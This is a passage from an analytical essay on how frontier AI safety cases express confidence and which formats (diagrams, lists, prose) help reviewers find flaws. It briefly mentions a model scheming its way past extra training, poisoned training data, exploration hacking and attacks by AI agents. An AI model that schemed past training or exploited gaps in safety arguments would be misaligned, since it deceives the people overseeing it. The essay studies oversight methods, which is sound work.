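| Take the model offline | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh is 80 per cent confidence that the steps follow each other without delay. Multiplying the confidence figures together gives about 17 per cent. Adding up the doubts instead, which is more cautious, gives 150 per cent, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Yet a reader who saw "the developer will take the model offline within one day" in a box with a test report underneath might think that part of the argument was settled.

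To reach 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven inputs, if all were equal. The claim is only a small part of the template, so a complete case would be even more demanding. The paper wrongly says that adding up the doubts requires the claims to be independent. This method gives a minimum level of confidence however the claims are related, which is why it is so pessimistic. The paper is right that multiplying requires independence, and it points out that the same staff and budget might be responsible for all three steps.

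Under both methods, every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the result, so a more thorough argument scores worse. Bloomfield and Rushby get 21.8 per cent instead of 17 when they rework the example, because they leave out the side-claim about delays, though they say that any side-claim should be multiplied in. A developer could get a better score by writing down fewer of its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, although they think multiplication is right for this example because each step is defined in terms of the one before.

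The other difficulty is where to get the probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* experiments with a panel of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy estimates a probability, sees a summary of the others' answers, and estimates again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

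The panel then judged the template's eight defeaters, giving seven of them a 62 to 73 per cent chance of being sustained. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past the extra training. If these estimates are right, the chance that none of the defeaters is sustained is at most 27 per cent, however they are related. According to the paper, developers will probably fix many of these problems in a real case, so the estimates apply to the template rather than to a finished argument.

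These numbers deserve little weight anyway. Forecasting questions have a definite answer after a few months, while a defeater such as "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is vague enough to be true in some sense whatever happens. The panel members are also 50 copies of one model with different job titles, so their estimates are less independent than they look. The estimates barely changed across ten repeats of the experiment, but the copies could agree because they all make the same mistake.

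### A risk model inside the claims

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues put the numbers inside their safety case instead. Their hypothetical developer measures how much effort hired testers need to defeat the safeguards on its AI assistant. It then uses a quantitative model to estimate how far that effort would deter real misuse, and how much risk remains. The developer compares the estimated risk with a threshold in C0, the top claim, and in C2, the claim about risk while the safeguards remain in place. It can also update the estimate after release if the safeguards become weaker.

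Each claim is still either true or false, but it is now about a quantity, which handles some kinds of uncertainty well. The developer only has to claim that the expected harm from misuse is low enough, not that nobody will ever misuse the assistant. Stating a quantity also gives the reader something definite to dispute, unlike "no unacceptable risk".

But the threshold doesn't reflect how likely the model is to be right. If the hired testers are less capable than real misusers, the estimate could be precise and much too low. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues give a qualitative argument that the testers are good enough, which a reviewer has to judge before trusting the estimate. The format makes this fairly easy, since the claims about the testers are in the same list as the claim about the risk.

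### The case against numbers

Goemans and colleagues state the threshold at the top of their template in words to avoid suggesting false rigour. They concede that words leave a lot of room for interpretation, but consider them the more honest choice for now. Probabilities interest them as a research topic, though they would want a method that works before using them.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) found little evidence that any proposed technique for quantifying confidence would give trustworthy results when used by ordinary safety practitioners. The people who propose these techniques rarely test them with experiments or historical cases. They usually work through one example and get a plausible answer.

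Bloomfield and Rushby describe how Graydon and Holloway altered such examples, for 12 methods, until the answers became implausible. In one example, a system's safety depends on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list's completeness falls from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in the system's safety falls only from about 89 per cent to 86 per cent. This would be a serious flaw in an AI safety case, where completeness is often the hardest thing to establish. In another example, a case has 19 strong claims and one very weak one, and the strong claims hide the weak one in the overall score.

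Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids both problems. It multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, so a very poor list of hazards would bring the total close to zero. A reviewer who follows Assurance 2.0 would also reject the very weak claim while checking the logic, before calculating anything.

The first reply is convincing. The second depends on reviewers being able to sort claims into acceptable and unacceptable before using any probabilities, and many claims about frontier AI fall in between. A reviewer who is 60 per cent confident that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to debate training could reasonably reject the claim, which stops the calculation, or accept it, in which case stronger claims might hide its weakness again. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with worked examples, and describe the probabilities in one of them as "plucked from the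 air". Such examples are fine for explaining a method, but they don't answer Graydon and Holloway's complaint about the lack of testing.

Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the qualitative information in a safety case to a single number.

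Expressing uncertainty in words can also mislead, though. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They contrast this with the 1986 Challenger disaster, when managers relied on numerical estimates of risk even though engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather. A developer could make either mistake with any of the three forms.

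### Is the notation at fault?

The published AI sketches state their claims as true or false mostly because their authors chose a simpler presentation than the notations allow. Both GSN and CAE permit "probably" in a box, or "80 per cent confident" beside it. Anthropic's graded headings, such as "somewhat unlikely", would fit in a box too. GSN also has assurance claim points for statements about confidence, and the CAE program Clarissa can colour each node by how confident the assessors are. A large diagram coloured this way might show where the doubts are concentrated better than pages of prose could.

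The notation is more to blame for hiding how claims combine. Basic GSN and CAE use the same kind of link whether a case needs every claim or only one of them, and neither requires the author to state whether two claims could fail together. A correct diagram can therefore omit information that would change the result from 55 per cent to 99.7. A numbered list or an essay can omit it too, though an essayist who adds a second argument will usually write something like "even if that fails".

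A label on each step, such as "all needed" or "any one is enough", would fix much of this without requiring anyone to trust a precise probability. A reader with even modest doubts about each of four claims labelled "all needed" can work out that the conclusion is considerably less certain than any one of them.

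## Do readers find more flaws in a diagram than in text?

A label such as "all needed" helps only the readers who notice it and think about what it means. An experiment could show whether readers do this more often with a diagram than with text. But nobody appears to have given reviewers the same frontier AI safety case in different forms and counted the flaws they found.

Engineers have drawn safety cases since the 1990s, but there is little evidence from the rest of safety engineering either. *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM 2* explains a newer diagram language and says that its benefits still need to be tested. The closest thing to a controlled study is about writers. Hobbs (2015), *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether the notation for a safety argument influences its structure. Hobbs (2019), *Experience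 with Assurance Case Preparation*, cites that experiment as some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. If so, GSN arguments may contain more flaws, but readers could still be better or worse at finding them.

### Argument maps in teaching

Teachers have studied a similar diagram, the argument map, in which lines connect a conclusion to the reasons for and against it. *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy, 2004) reported that students who practised mapping arguments on a computer improved more on a critical thinking test than students taught in other ways. The maps also showed students' mistakes, such as treating premises that only work together as separate reasons. Basic GSN and CAE would not reveal that mistake, because they use the same link for both kinds of support.

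Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) found that students who read an argument as a map remembered more of it than students who read it as text, but did not understand it any better.

Twardy's result suggests a benefit mainly for authors, since the students learned by making maps. The reading result is closer to what a reviewer does, and a better memory would help a reviewer connect page 20 of a risk report with page 60. But the students only had to take in what an argument said, while a safety reviewer also has to notice what it leaves out, which usually takes knowledge of the subject. Elsewhere in software engineering, experiments have found that text works better for some tasks and diagrams for others, so the classroom results may not carry over to safety reviews.

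### One argument in five kinds of text

In 2008 Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, suggested that diagrams suit some people and confuse others. Holloway, an engineer at NASA, was one of the others. The paper sets out one small argument, about a control system with three hazards, in five kinds of text:

- normal prose;
- structured prose;
- an outline with numbered claims;
- a two-column proof, with statements on the left and reasons on the right;
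- nested brackets, in the style of the programming language LISP.

Holloway did not test any of them. The proof looks the most rigorous, but it omits a premise that the prose version includes. One hazard, H2, is catastrophic, so the developers have to keep its probability below one in a million per year. The prose version calls it "catastrophic hazard H2". The proof gives the limit for catastrophic hazards, states that H2 is less likely than that, and concludes that the developers have dealt with it, but never states that H2 is catastrophic.

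The prose version also has a slip, where it says that all identified hazards "have been identified" instead of "eliminated". That mistake would be hard to miss in a short outline.

A more serious gap is that none of the five versions states its assumption that the developers had identified every hazard, as the map-system case did. Rewriting the argument five times didn't make this assumption explicit, although a reader who already knew to look for it could find it in any version.

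Holloway bases the case for text on people's preferences, but someone can enjoy reading prose and still miss more flaws in it than in a diagram. Holloway also asks a better question, whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. For a frontier AI model the second is presumably worse, so an experiment should measure how often it happens. Holloway thought a good experiment would be very difficult, and that this probably explained why nobody seemed to have done one.

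The paper ends by predicting that safety engineers will eventually settle on text, with diagrams in a supporting role, as lawyers and philosophers have. NASA researchers have continued to develop alternatives to diagrams. Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two more, one like a monograph and one in a table, and *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* describes a text notation that includes counter-arguments. Text can therefore have a proper place for defeaters, as CAE diagrams do.

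### Which flaws did reviewers find in real cases?

Holloway had earlier worked with Greenwell, Knight and others on *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, for which two of the team independently looked for bad reasoning in three real safety arguments. Two of the arguments were about European air traffic, and the reviewers read only the parts of those documents in GSN. The third, about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, was in bulleted prose.

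| Safety case | Form reviewed | Pages | Flaws found by A | Flaws found by B | Found by both | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | GSN | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Running all European airspace as one system | GSN | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste | Prose | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The reviewers later agreed that one of A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken.)

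The reviewers found 43 flaws in 11 pages of GSN and two in 22 pages of prose. The prose argument may have been better, or the diagrams may have made flaws easier to see. We can't tell which, because nobody knows how many flaws each case actually had. The reviewers agreed that the waste case was the most compelling of the three, but an argument can be compelling without being sound. They also skipped the written parts of the air traffic documents, which may have contained some of the missing support.

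The disagreement between the reviewers is more informative. In the first case, 15 of the 29 flaws were instances of one bad inference. Reviewer A flagged it a few times and then stopped, while reviewer B flagged it every time. Counting it once leaves 15 different problems, only one of which both reviewers found. With differences this large, an apparent benefit of a notation in a small experiment could easily be due to the reviewers' skill.

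The bad reasoning often looks normal in GSN. For example, one claim in the first case is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Four premises support this claim, but three of them are only that someone has specified parts of the training, and an author can specify a useless course in detail. The arrows are all allowed in GSN, so to find the flaw a reader has to read the boxes and think about what "valid" means.

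One argument in the second case is that the whole airspace is safe because each region is safe. It doesn't cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both reviewers caught this omission, and a careful reader could catch it just as easily in a paragraph.

Greenwell and colleagues used these findings and five existing lists of fallacies to compile a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight groups. They did not study how notation affects the fallacies, so the last column here is only a guess based on how the notations work.

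| Group | Fallacies | What goes wrong | Would a diagram help the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The argument assumes its own conclusion | Sometimes, though an author can reword the claim and use it again |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material distracts from a weak claim | A little, since boxes have less room for it |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The author relies on an irrelevant authority or comparison | No |
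| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The author misuses statistics, for instance with an unrepresentative sample | No |
| Unsupported assertions | 3 | A claim has no evidence | Yes, if the box below it is empty |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | A claim holds in some circumstances but the author doesn't show that it holds generally | No |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | A seemingly complete argument lacks something it needs | Only if the author drew a place for it |
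| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Words are vague or change their meaning | No, and short labels could make it worse |

Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in the three cases is strictly formal. A formal fallacy is one that a reader could detect from the argument's shape alone, even if meaningless symbols replaced the words. A diagram mainly shows an argument's shape, so it should help least with the flaws these reviewers found. It could still help indirectly if readers spend less effort following the argument and more judging it, but somebody would have to test that.

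### Reassurance without information

A reader who misses a flaw in a safety case can also come away more confident than before. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) study safety activities that provide assurance where none is warranted. One way to spot false assurance is to ask whether a document would have looked the same if the system had been unsafe, in which case reading it shouldn't change anyone's mind about the system's safety.

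The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft seems to fail that test. It took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. By the review's account, given in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In September 2006, about 18 months after they finished it, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air and all 14 people on board died.

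The Haddon-Cave Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes its explanation that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. People who start from that assumption will probably conclude that the aircraft is safe whether or not it is, and a neat document makes the conclusion look as if it came from the evidence.

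Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, mostly blames process and incentives. His speech *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) lists shortcomings including routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, audits that checked only whether people had followed the process, and safety assumed in advance. *Piper 25* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), another of his speeches, describes a fundamental failure of leadership, culture and priorities during a period of reorganisation and funding cuts.

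A few items on his list are about presentation, including excessive length, obscure language and losing sight of the main issues among the details. Supporters of diagrams could reasonably say that a diagram would have helped with those. But the review also warned users of GSN or CAE against assuming that the system is safe and then looking for evidence to support that. It recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

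### Same notation, different question

Hobbs sees Nimrod as a warning about GSN in particular, because a GSN author sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. Hobbs's company, BlackBerry QNX, makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. It prepared safety cases for that operating system in six years between 2010 and 2016, using GSN alongside a Bayesian network, and each one satisfied the auditors.

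For its 2018 certification, QNX kept GSN but dropped the Bayesian network and changed the engineers' task to recording every doubt they could think of and then trying to eliminate each one. This uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier safety cases had missed, and the company had to send the certifier thirteen requests for time to make corrections.

One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submit new code for review. Programmers had always said yes when asked whether people followed the rule. But when they were asked if they could think of a time when someone hadn't, some said that people didn't always publish new results after revising their code. This had bothered them for some time, but nobody had given them a good opportunity to mention it.

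QNX had no comparison group, and people who examine a product for a seventh time may find new problems whatever method they use. Still, GSN can't explain the improvement, since the company had used it all along. The new question seems a much better explanation, and reviewers could ask it about an essay too. Hawkins (2025), writing from York, the university where GSN was developed, takes a similar view in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* and argues that a better process will improve safety cases more than new notations and tools.

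### Language models as reviewers

Language models could review every version of a safety case, which would be far too much work for people. GPT-4, which Sivakumar and colleagues tested in 2023, is now an old model, but later researchers have kept their structured prose format. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues converted four assurance cases that people had drawn in GSN into structured prose, then had four models review them. They expected the prose to be easier for the models to interpret, but they didn't give the models the original diagrams for comparison.

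Yu and colleagues rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). When they gave GPT-4.1 step-by-step instructions and an example of a good review, its average score for informativeness improved from about 3.2 to 1.3. But its score for coherence, which measures how often and how badly a model makes things up, stayed at about 2.2. GPT-4.1's reviews became much more detailed but no more accurate, so they could easily give false assurance. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, improved on both measures. One person did all of the final ratings, and there was no complete list of the real flaws to check the reviews against.

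Some errors were easy to confirm, however. All four models sometimes missed goals already marked as undeveloped, which ought to be among the easiest flaws to find. In a safety case for a drug pump, two goals had the same label, G3. One had evidence beneath it and the other had nothing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had any support. The conversion to text may have contributed to this mistake, since a person looking at the diagram could probably have told the two goals apart by their positions, but this is only one example.

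These four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model would find. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, set out to learn "whether there was any science behind the buzz". Yu and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman concluded a definite answer would take more research.

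A case can also be represented as a graph, an option between text and pictures. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) does this with linked nodes that each have text attached, and notes that most earlier automated methods used rules or text. A graph gives a model the structure of the argument without making it read an image. Nobody seems to have tested whether models find more flaws with text, a graph or an image. When a developer's own model does the reviewing, as Claude did for Anthropic's report, a better format won't remove the conflict of interest.

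### An experiment that would decide it

The example about poisoned training data in Balesni and colleagues' paper would make good material, because it already exists as both text and a diagram. The experiment could work like this:

1. **Write three versions.** One is an essay, one is a numbered list, and one is a CAE diagram whose boxes use exactly the same words as the list. All three contain the same claims and evidence.
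2. **Plant twelve flaws.** There are two each of six kinds: a claim without support, evidence about the wrong thing, a missing item in a list, a word that changes its meaning, a threshold that doesn't match the claim above it, and two lines of evidence that share an unstated assumption. Independent experts confirm that every flaw is in every version.
3. **Assign reviewers at random.** Half are safety engineers and half are AI researchers, with a separate random draw for each group. Everyone gets the same amount of practice with their format.
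4. **Give everyone two hours.** Reviewers mark each flaw and explain what is wrong. A fixed time matters because people find the easy flaws first, so someone who stops early would get a flattering hourly rate.
5. **Count flaws found per hour.** The markers see only the reviewers' explanations, with no sign of which version they read. They count false alarms separately, so that nobody can do well by objecting to everything.

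Additional reviewers should get versions without the planted flaws, and all reviewers should say at the end how confident they are in the conclusion. If readers of the flawed diagram are as confident as readers of the sound one, the diagram reassures people whether or not the argument is sound. A format could have this problem even if its readers find many flaws per hour.

The experiment would need a lot of reviewers. Suppose reviewers find four planted flaws an hour on average, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one flaw per hour between two forms, the researchers would need about 64 reviewers for each form, or 192 for all three, plus those who get the sound versions. There may not be that many people who can competently review an AI safety case.

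A study could use fewer reviewers if each person reviewed three different sketches, each in a different form, because a good reviewer would then raise the scores of all three forms equally. If half of the variation in scores comes from differences in reviewers' ability, about 34 people would be enough. The researchers would have to rotate the sketches and forms so that an easy sketch didn't favour one form. They could also test the same materials cheaply on current language models, but a form that helps a model find flaws may not help a person.

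The comparison between the list and the diagram matters most. If readers do equally well with both and worse with the essay, developers should number their claims, and drawing them is optional. If readers do better with the diagram than with the list, supporters of diagrams will have the evidence they have lacked since the 1990s. If the diagram helps safety engineers but slows down AI researchers, the benefit probably comes from training.

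Even a clear experimental result would apply only to the flaws that the experimenter had thought to plant. The cyber template's most serious omission turned out to be attacks by the AI agents themselves, which an experimenter in 2024 might well not have thought to include.
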